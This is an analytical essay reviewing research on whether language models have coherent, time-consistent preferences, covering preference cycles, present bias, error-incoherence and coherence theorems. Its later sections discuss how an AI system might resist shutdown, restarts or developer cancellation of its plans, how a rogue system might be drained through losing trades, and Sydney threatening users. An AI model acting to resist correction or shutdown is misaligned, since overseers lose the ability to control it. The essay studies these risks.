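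The models copied people even when the people's choices revealed no preference for either currency. Anyone would take 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas if the currencies were worth the same, but reading about such choices still made the models favor Tenits about as much as before. In another experiment, the models became more averse to losses after reading that people in a study were. The effect was almost the same whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583.

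Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models research abstracts that described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading about strong loss aversion, compared with 1.09 times without any abstract. But they had instructed it to use only the information provided, so it may have been following that instruction.

These experiments show that two older models copied behavior described in the prompt. The experiments did not test delayed rewards, and they can't establish how much of a model's behavior comes from similar descriptions in its training data.

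A bias copied from people can also still do harm, for example when an agent spends its user's money as an impatient person would. Imitating a typical person doesn't explain why many newer models are more patient than people, although they could be imitating a financial adviser. Whether a model is imitating people matters most for predicting its behavior, because an imitator's patience could change with the person it seems to be speaking for. The smaller effect at five units also suggests that copied biases may weaken when acting on them means losing more.

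The same method would work for delay. One prompt could report that people chose 11 Tenits today over 12 next week, which is evidence of impatience. Another could report that they chose 12 today over 11 next week, which patient people would do too. If both prompts made a model less willing to wait, it would be copying the choice of "today" without working out what that choice implied. A researcher could also ask the model, in separate sessions, to choose for itself and to predict what a typical person would choose. If the model is imitating people, the two sets of answers should change together as the rewards, delays and language vary.

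Each explanation predicts a different result when the test changes:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Swap the order of the options | The choice stays with the position |
| Sensitivity to wording | Describe the same dates and amounts differently | The reversal appears in only some wordings |
| Recitation | Use invented currencies and unusual amounts | The reversal disappears |
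| Imitation | Describe other people as patient or impatient | The model's choices follow the description |
| No real reward | Pay in searches that the agent needs | The reversal appears only with useless points |
| Present bias in the model | Make all of these changes, and ask before and at the moment of choice | The agent still plans to wait and then takes the earlier reward |

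## Comparisons across model sizes, generations and amounts of reasoning

Many of the models in these experiments were small or already out of date, so it matters whether their inconsistencies disappear as models improve. Preference cycles mostly disappear, but the results for gambles are mixed. None of the studies discussed here measured whether newer or larger models keep to their plans better than older or smaller ones.

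### Fewer cycles in larger models

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

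They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their formula, the utility of an event x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the event with the higher mean 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

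Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three events and calculated the probability that a model's answers formed a cycle, like the professor's preferences among the three contracts. A model that answered by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The largest models had a probability below 1%.

Part of this drop may come from larger models being more decisive, since they expressed stronger preferences in this study. Suppose a model always ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the better option only 80% of the time in each pair. Its answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. If it picks the better option 99% of the time, the rate falls to about 1%, although the ranking hasn't changed. The drop still matters to someone running such an agent, because a trader can also collect fees from cycles that arise by chance.

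Later studies also found that cycles are now rare. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas such as religion and public policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6% and the best model 95.6%, so this measure now barely separates small models from large ones. These preferences did not work as incentives in behavioral experiments.

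*AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) replicated the link between capability and coherence with new questions and a wider range of models. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's most capable models scored a perfect 1 on transitivity, and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B scored 0.957.

### Improving one of the options

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices may not fit new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this using the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

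The researchers took 146 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave a ladder of seven steps for each statement, with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 then checked that each ladder ran from worst to best, and 100 passed. Models chose between each step and each of 30 comparison statements, 20 times per pair.

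A ladder passes against a comparison statement if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but if the fifth is 48% instead of 65%, the ladder fails. Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5% passed. These are the six models tested both ways:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
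|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size was a poor predictor of score. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than GPT-5.4 at both settings, and Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent. Reasoning mattered more than size within the GPT-5.4 family, where the smallest model with reasoning outscored the largest without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score by almost nine points.

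These failures can occur with very few cycles. A ladder passes only if all six of its steps up hold, so if each held 92% of the time independently, only 61% of ladders would pass. Most dips also don't have to create a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time and the improved A beats B 80% of the time, the model still favors both over B. A cycle appears only if the dip takes the rate below 50%, so that the model prefers A to B, the improved A to A, and B to the improved A.

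Passing is also weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because a completely flat ladder passes. A model that rejects every version of a statement, for example, has seven win rates of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates stayed almost flat from the worst version to the best. With reasoning, its choices showed a statistically significant upward trend in only 58% of cases, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning, which passed far less often. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but reduced the percentage of cases with a significant upward trend. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from steadier answers rather than from values that track the improvement.

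The models recognized the improvements when they saw two versions of the same statement side by side, picking the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Scores were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to real disagreement in the training data, but these two categories had only one and three ladders.

### Transitivity in Llama models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used five sets of gambles designed to produce cyclic preferences, all taken from experiments with people. One set runs in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who chooses the bigger prize when the chances look similar, but the better chance when they clearly differ, will prefer each gamble to the next and the last gamble to the first.

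The researchers collected 60,000 choices from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were further trained to chat or follow instructions. None could reason before answering.

Song and colleagues applied two definitions of transitivity that allow for randomness. Under the first, a model that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time must also choose A over C at least half the time. The second assumes that the model draws a complete ranking at random each time it answers. If 90% of its rankings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must put A above C, so a model that chooses A over C only 60% of the time fails the second test, though it passes the first. A model that draws the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often passes the second test but fails the first.

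Of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. Ten of these concerned the second definition, and only one was the majority cycle that a trader could exploit most reliably. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the newer generation didn't do better than the older one, although 11 violations are too few to establish a trend.

All the violations came from models with the further training. Song and colleagues suspect that this training makes answers more variable. The base models may also have passed because they had hardly any preferences to contradict. A model that always chose the first gamble would score 50% on every pair and pass both tests, because the researchers combined both orders of each question.

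### Better beliefs and more human preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires. Larger models came closer to this average. The same trend held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when the gamble was a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and the outcomes were victories by particular candidates.

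This is indirect evidence about the independence axiom. The average gap can be small even when the gap is large near certainty, where Allais-type reversals usually occur. The utilities also come from how often a model picks one event over another, and even an agent that obeys the axiom may weigh gambles on a different scale.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a trend in the other direction. They put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and six tested preferences about risk, uncertainty and delay. They classified each answer as rational, as the mistake most people make, or as neither. Within each of four model families, they compared a large recent model with an older one and with a smaller one:

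| Change in rational answers, in percentage points | Belief questions | Preference questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older to newer model | +41 | −23 |
| Smaller to larger model | +24 | −33 |

The difference between belief and preference questions is clearest in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but answered five of the six preference questions as most people do. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find the correct answer to questions that have one.

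Some of the "irrational" preferences are not inconsistent. One question offers an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and refusing counts as a human mistake, but a cautious agent can refuse that bet once without violating any axiom. The size comparison is also imperfect. It treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The trend may also have ended with that generation. None of the 12 models had a reasoning mode. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models follow expected value more often. In other experiments, reasoning improved compliance with the independence axiom and reduced conflicts between choices and prices.

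Advice on how to reason did not have the same effect. Telling the models to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about four points. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, adding a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further gain. Adding a summary of the theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut the share of rational answers by 29 points. The models may have copied the behavior in the summary, as GPT-4o did in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments after reading about loss aversion.

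### Trends in patience and plans

One of the six preference questions tests stationarity. It offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers all 100 times, taking the $100 today in the first pair but waiting for the $110 in the second. Llama 3 70B did so 93 times, and GPT-4 never did.

These are the clearest violations of stationarity in the experiments covered here, and they go in the direction of present bias. A model that gave the same answers when each choice actually came up could be exploited by the money pump for present bias. But Bini and colleagues asked both questions in one prompt, using a textbook example that the models had probably seen in training. They also pooled this question with five about risk when estimating the effects of size and generation, so the estimates don't establish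 a trend in choices about delay.

Other evidence on delay is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve, which implies preference reversals, fit larger models' choices about delayed money better than an exponential one. They excluded models whose answers were too erratic to give a curve. In *EconEvals*, by contrast, newer models generally came closer to applying a single interest rate. Both groups inferred consistency from answers given at one time.

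More reasoning doesn't reliably improve how models handle delayed rewards. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, it made the 4B model less willing to wait. They describe the model's reasoning as justification after the fact, such as citing inflation as a reason not to wait seven days. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the responses of Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B in reasoning mode to rewards and delays were often less regular than those of Llama models.

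Mazeika and colleagues came closest to asking directly about changed preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two events had flipped, and measured how strongly the model favored each future. Larger models were more averse to flips in their strongest preferences, as a sophisticated chooser would be. But a model could be averse to a reversal and still reverse.

To find a trend in time consistency, a researcher would have to record plans and later choices for several generations of one model family, using the same task and the same amount of reasoning.

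### Variance as a share of error

Anthropic researchers and others have used the word "incoherence" for something different. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

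Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the total variance divided by the total error. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 95 half the time and 105 the other half is more accurate, with a squared error of 25, but all of that error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible value.

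Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. Their main results concern three kinds of comparison:

- **Length of reasoning:** Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions.
- **Size:** As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.
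- **Reasoning budget:** Allowing models to reason more improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

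*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the first result supports the conclusion, because the main experiment groups questions by how long models reason about them. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that models reason longer about harder questions, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. This still doesn't establish that long reasoning causes erratic answers, since a model that is unsure from the start may both reason longer and answer less consistently.

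Comparisons between models of different ability are harder to interpret. In the programming tasks, each automatic check of the code counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes a check with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that check is p. Improvement on a single check therefore raises the measure, from 0.05 to 0.95 if the pass rate rises from 5% to 95%.

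Another post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes the general objection that high error-incoherence need not be reassuring about a model's goals, since a nearly perfect model could have it while a rock has none. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that tiny errors made up mostly of variance would be a much better position to be in. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to very capable systems. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes, which need different fixes.

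### A steady agent that reverses and an erratic one that doesn't

Tests of error-incoherence compare several attempts at the same decision, whereas tests of time consistency compare a plan with a later decision. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a company wants its agent to wait for $110 in week eleven instead of taking $100 in week ten. The first agent has β = 0.7 and δ = 1 and answers without any randomness. The second has no present bias and prefers to wait at every date, but takes the $100 by mistake 5% of the time. Counting a week-ten decision to wait as 1 and a decision to take the $100 as 0 gives:

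| | Present-biased agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to wait in week zero | 100% | 95% |
| Waits in week ten | 0% | 95% |
| Bias² in week ten | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Variance in week ten | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.95 |

The present-biased agent abandons its plan every time, yet its error-incoherence is 0 because it always makes the same choice in week ten. The erratic agent's error-incoherence is close to the maximum, but its plans and choices disagree only by chance.

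A rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning is therefore not evidence that preferences change over time. But it makes such changes harder to detect, because chance alone will produce more disagreement between plans and actions in long tasks.

Erratic choices and present bias also need different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If a company polled three copies of the erratic agent before each trade, a majority vote would cut the chance of wrongly taking the $100 from 5% to about 0.7%. Voting would not help the present-biased agent, because all three copies would choose the $100.

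## Arguments about whether capable agents will become coherent

Polling several copies of an agent can't remove present bias, but a well-known argument implies that the bias will disappear anyway as agents become more capable. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed it later. In outline:

1. If an agent's choices don't maximize expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
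2. Highly capable agents will avoid such losses.
3. Highly capable agents will therefore act as if they maximize the expected value of a single utility function.

The conclusion is only about behavior, so the agent doesn't need to store or calculate any utilities. People who worry about AI often add that such an agent will pursue goals in the world and will therefore gather resources and resist shutdown. Preference cycles have become less common as models have grown, which fits the conclusion, but critics have attacked both premises and this added claim.

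### Whether incoherence always risks a sure loss

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for the first premise and concluded that none of them establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences obey the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but it doesn't cover losses. Dutch book theorems cover losses but concern beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem also covers losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

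The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps, which depend on further assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the axioms, but Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can describe this, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

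A trader could try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg and dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so the policy never makes it act against its preferences.

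Thornley's policy doesn't work for an agent that reverses its plans. In week ten, the agent with β = 0.7 prefers the $100, so it would have to act against its current preference to keep to its plan. The policy also requires a record of what the agent has turned down, which a model answering stateless calls doesn't have.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no trader can profit from a series of swaps that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it will then go from C back to A only if someone pays it. Thornley accepted the proof but objected that it rules out only cycles, and maximizing expected utility requires more than that. Shah had noted that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every swap, and prices that don't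 depend on time. The theorem therefore can't rule out an agent that pays for the $110 in week zero and pays again to swap back in week ten.

John Wentworth and a co-author gave a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite of the three and John's least favorite. John therefore blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have preferential gaps.

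John and David can do better by making a deal before any offers arrive. Each agrees to give up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Suppose they would otherwise get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If John's concession moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and David's moves ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 50%, which leaves both better off. Wentworth concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones.

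Thornley responded that the friends need the deal only because they judge each offer without looking ahead. If they knew that a pepperoni offer would follow, they could accept anchovy first. If they didn't know, they would never find out what they had missed, so they would have no reason to change. He granted that a designer or a training process could look ahead for them.

Even then, the benefit depends on which opportunities come up. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. In half of cases, a better version of A is available only if the agent first picks B, and in the other half, a better version of B is available only if it first picks A. An agent that picks A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is, so training it to always pick A would not make it miss fewer improvements.

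Thornley has since partly changed his view on transitivity. A critic described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, the agent sometimes picks C. It then pays a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it ends up with A but two cents poorer than if it had picked A at the start. An agent that knew about all three offers in advance would avoid this loss by picking A. But Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know their future trades, so there may be reason to expect their preferences to be transitive. An agent buying things online rarely knows what the next seller will offer, so this concession applies to many practical cases.

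The philosopher Adam Bales points out that there is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. This may be a bad use of a penny, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a lower chance of disaster in return.

### What an agent gains by avoiding exploitation

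Bales also doubts the second premise, that capable agents will avoid exploitation. Many successful institutions don't avoid it. Suppose two members of a three-person company board prefer X to Y, a different pair prefers Y to Z, and the remaining pair prefers Z to X. Majority votes then produce a cycle, yet companies under strong competitive pressure still make decisions this way. A democracy's preferences also change when a new party takes power, and the new government may undo policies that the previous one paid for.

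Immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and be able to supply the right goods. Even a perfectly coherent agent can lose money to fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Customers of the office shop that Claudius ran, for example, got discounts without using a money pump, just by asking.

Making an agent coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at judging investments or detecting fraud. Full coherence may require too much computation as well. For beliefs, Dragonevskiy points out that checking every small group of statements for contradictions is manageable, but checking all the statements together is notoriously hard. He predicts that training a model against bets on groups up to a certain size will make it consistent on new groups of that size, but not on larger ones. A model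 trained on pairs of statements could therefore still lose money on bets involving sets of three.

Bales describes another disadvantage of becoming coherent, which arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences would have to lack at least one of these. If it preferred A to C instead, it might pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. The original system therefore has a reason not to make its successor coherent.

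Bales suggests that greater intelligence might make agents less coherent, because finer distinctions between outcomes create more chances for contradiction. The rarity of cycles in large language models counts against this, but the cycle tests used very different events. Ajayi and colleagues found many more failures when they compared models' choices among seven slightly different versions of the same statement, so models that are coherent about very different outcomes may still be incoherent about similar ones.

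Bales draws the weaker conclusion that capable systems will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. If so, agents would overcome present bias first in common commercial offers, and perhaps never in private decisions about when to finish a task.

### Coherent behavior without goals

Even if the argument works, Shah doubts that its conclusion is informative, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened to an agent so far and a its next action. Then define:

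U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any behavior maximizes some utility function, because a function can give the highest score to exactly what the agent does. A robot that twitches forever maximizes such a function without pursuing anything in the world. So does an agent that pays $1 to swap $100 for $110 and another $1 to swap back. Coherence in this sense rules out no behavior, so it can't imply that an agent will seize resources or resist shutdown.

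Defenders reply that nobody trains an agent to maximize such a function. Training usually grades outcomes, and an agent that goes in circles gets worse outcomes. Shah agrees that people will probably build agents that pursue goals, but argues that this conclusion depends on what people build and how they train it, and doesn't follow from the theorems alone.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes that the agent values only the state it ends up in, and nothing that happens on the way. With this extra assumption, coherence rules out some behavior. For example, an agent that cares only about its final bank balance can't justify paying two fees to get back to where it started. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in, and the proof fails without this.

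The theorem assumes that an agent cares only about the final state, which rules out present bias. Such an agent doesn't care when money arrives, so it gives no extra weight to money received today. The theorem can show that an agent with these goals would waste money by reversing its plans, but not that agents will have these goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals, meaning consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Shah replies that the argument works if the agent already cares about fairly simple things, but that this requires assuming most of what the argument was meant to prove. They disagree partly about the starting point. Grace's seems reasonable for a company's purchasing agent instructed to get good value, but it is much less clear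 that it fits a model that has only learned to continue text.

### Goldstein's case that language models must be incoherent

Goldstein reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Omohundro and Yudkowsky. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he argues that language models will remain exploitable however large they become, because they choose the most likely answer instead of the best option.

The argument begins with an assumption he calls semantic coherence: a model's probabilities for different sentences fit together according to what the sentences mean. For example, its probability of answering yes to "Is A true?" should equal its probability of answering no to "Is A not true?" He also assumes that the model is unsure which preferences to express. Suppose it divides its probability among four rankings of three options:

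| Ranking, best to worst | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Total for yes | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. It will then pay for a series of swaps that returns it to its original option. If it instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, its choices can form a cycle even when they reflect a mix of only two rankings.

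Goldstein gives a similar example for beliefs. A and B are two events that can't both happen, and the model gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three pairs of probabilities for them: 30% and 40%, 10% and 20%, and 20% and 10%. Its most probable answer is 30% when asked about A alone and 40% when asked about B alone. But its most probable answer for "A or B" is 30%, because two of the three pairs add up to 30%. It will therefore pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A happens and $40 for the same bet on B, sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could take the weighted average of the three pairs, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and a consistent 46% for "A or B".

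The examples are correct, but uncertainty doesn't always lead to a cycle in a model that gives its most probable answers. If a single ranking has more than half the probability, the model follows it in every pair. Even without such a majority, the answers may be consistent. For example, a model that gives 40% to the ranking A-B-C, 30% to B-A-C and 30% to B-C-A chooses B over A, A over C and B over C, which matches the ranking B-A-C.

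The measurements suggest that cycles are uncommon. They were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, and Song and colleagues found almost none in models' majority choices, even with gambles designed to produce them. Goldstein expects cycles to be routine, because models usually spread probability over several possible next words. But a model may spread probability over several ways to phrase an answer while putting nearly all of it on one option.

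Training also affects how coherent a model becomes. Goldstein expects models to remain uncertain because their training rewards accurate predictions of varied human text and penalizes extreme predictions. But companies then train chat models further, rewarding some answers over others. Goldstein considers this further training irrelevant because the model still picks its words from a set of probabilities, but it matters if it makes one answer far more probable than the rest. For instance, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk, and it applied almost exactly that attitude to new questions.

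A model in reasoning mode can also avoid this problem. If it writes out the average of the three pairs, that calculation makes 21%, 25% and 46% its most likely answers. The choice still depends on word probabilities, but those probabilities now follow from a calculation of the kind Goldstein says models can't make when they choose.

Goldstein accepts that a model may be coherent within one conversation. A model that can see it gave 30% for A and 40% for B will probably give 70% for "A or B". He distinguishes the agent of the model, which may be incoherent across separate conversations, from the agent of the context, which may be coherent until its conversation ends. He compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser because it sticks to its earlier choices. His argument therefore applies best to a model that answers separate questions without reasoning or memory. Researchers often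 test models this way, but companies don't usually run agents this way.

### Exploiting a dangerous AI system

Goldstein thinks exploitability could help people control AI. If language models gained many resources and pursued goals that conflicted with humanity's, people could repeatedly offer them losing trades until they had little left. Because a model can avoid exploitation by remembering its choices, he also suggests that short conversations may be safer. He gives the example of Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in long conversations in 2023, after which Microsoft limited their length.

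Using losing trades to drain a system's money would be a poor safeguard, because it works only if the system has cyclic preferences, accepts the trades, and keeps accepting them after it has lost money. A system that can carry out a long plan against people's wishes probably keeps records, so it could notice the pattern. It could also refuse to trade with anyone who wants to stop it.

If a government can drain an AI system's accounts by offering it a series of swaps, so can a criminal, and an ordinary company's purchasing agent is a more convenient target than a rogue system. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to remove this weakness long before anyone needs to use it in an emergency. Limiting an agent's memory is more practical because it doesn't depend on finding a cycle of swaps the agent will accept, but it also makes the agent less useful for long tasks.

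### Self-binding and abandoned plans

Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, an agent that foresees its own time inconsistency has a reason to get rid of it. Bales's cyclic system doesn't want a transitive successor. But in week zero, the agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 gives equal weight to a dollar in week ten and a dollar in week eleven, so if it could design the agent that will choose in week ten, it would give that agent no present bias. An agent that can edit its own instructions could do the same by writing itself a rule, much as John and David sign a contract before the offers arrive. It would still want the rule to start next week, because today it prefers to take any immediate reward.

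This kind of self-binding can look like an agent protecting its utility function from modification, as Omohundro predicted AI systems would do. A sophisticated agent that pays $7 to lock in the $110 is also preventing a future change, but one that its own later choice would cause. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the agent would also resist a change made by its developers.

A researcher could test whether an agent wants to protect its plan only from its own reversal, or from people as well, by offering it two ways to lock in the plan. Both locks would stop the agent from swapping back in week ten, but only the first would let the company cancel the plan. An agent that worries only about its own reversal has no reason to pay more for the second lock, so paying extra would suggest that it also wants to protect the plan from people. Refusing to pay extra would be weaker evidence that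 it doesn't, since the agent might not expect the company to interfere.

Goldstein describes how an agent whose preferences took shape during a long conversation might resist a restart to protect its current plans. It may expect the restarted copy to have different preferences, even though the copy runs on the same weights. An agent has less reason to object if its preferences belong to the underlying model and stay the same in every conversation, because its successor will share them.

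A naive agent with present bias won't restrict its later choices in advance, and may abandon long plans. Suppose a plan requires eight units of effort at step ten and brings a benefit of ten units at step eleven. At the start, an agent with β = 0.7 counts the benefit as 7 and the effort as 5.6, so it plans to go ahead. At step ten, it counts the effort as 8 but the benefit still as 7, so it gives up.

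Present bias could make a harmful scheme less likely to succeed, because the agent may skip effort it had planned for a later step. But that effort might equally be a safety check the agent had promised to carry out, so present bias isn't a reliable protection. It also gives developers a practical reason to prefer agents that keep to their plans, and keeping to plans would make an agent with bad goals more persistent.

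### Traders, training rewards and developers

Bales's doubts about exploitation apply mainly to the pressure traders put on agents to become coherent. That pressure is probably weak for now, because when a trader exploits a language model, the user loses the money and the model's weights stay the same. The next copy will accept the same trade unless the company retrains the model or changes its instructions. Trading losses therefore make agents more coherent mainly when customers complain or stop paying.

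Training changes the model directly, without needing anyone to exploit it. If an agent receives a reward at the end of a long task, abandoning a plan lowers that reward whenever it worsens the final result. Training is therefore more likely than trading to remove present bias, but only in the situations it includes. If every training task ends by step nine, training can't penalize an agent for swapping back at step ten.

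What the reward measures also matters. Reason and colleagues point out that a sure loss from badly updated forecasts shows that an agent's valuations conflict, but doesn't imply that either forecast is inaccurate. Grading each forecast for accuracy is therefore different from checking that the forecasts agree. Similarly, rewarding good plans and good individual decisions separately could produce an agent whose decisions don't match its plans. To prevent this, a training task would have to record the plan and reward the agent for how the whole sequence turned out.

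Developers choose these tasks and rewards, so they influence an agent's coherence more than traders or the agent's own preference for coherence do. They can also have other software store the plan and block any later swap, without changing the model. Most customers want agents that finish what they start, so developers have a reason to make agents coherent over time.

But developers may not want complete coherence. Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences on purpose, so that an agent has no preference between shutting down sooner and later and won't give anything up to influence the timing. Such an agent could still keep to its plans while it was running. *Why Not Subagents?* counts against the proposal if training tends to fill in missing preferences, and Thornley accepts that it might.
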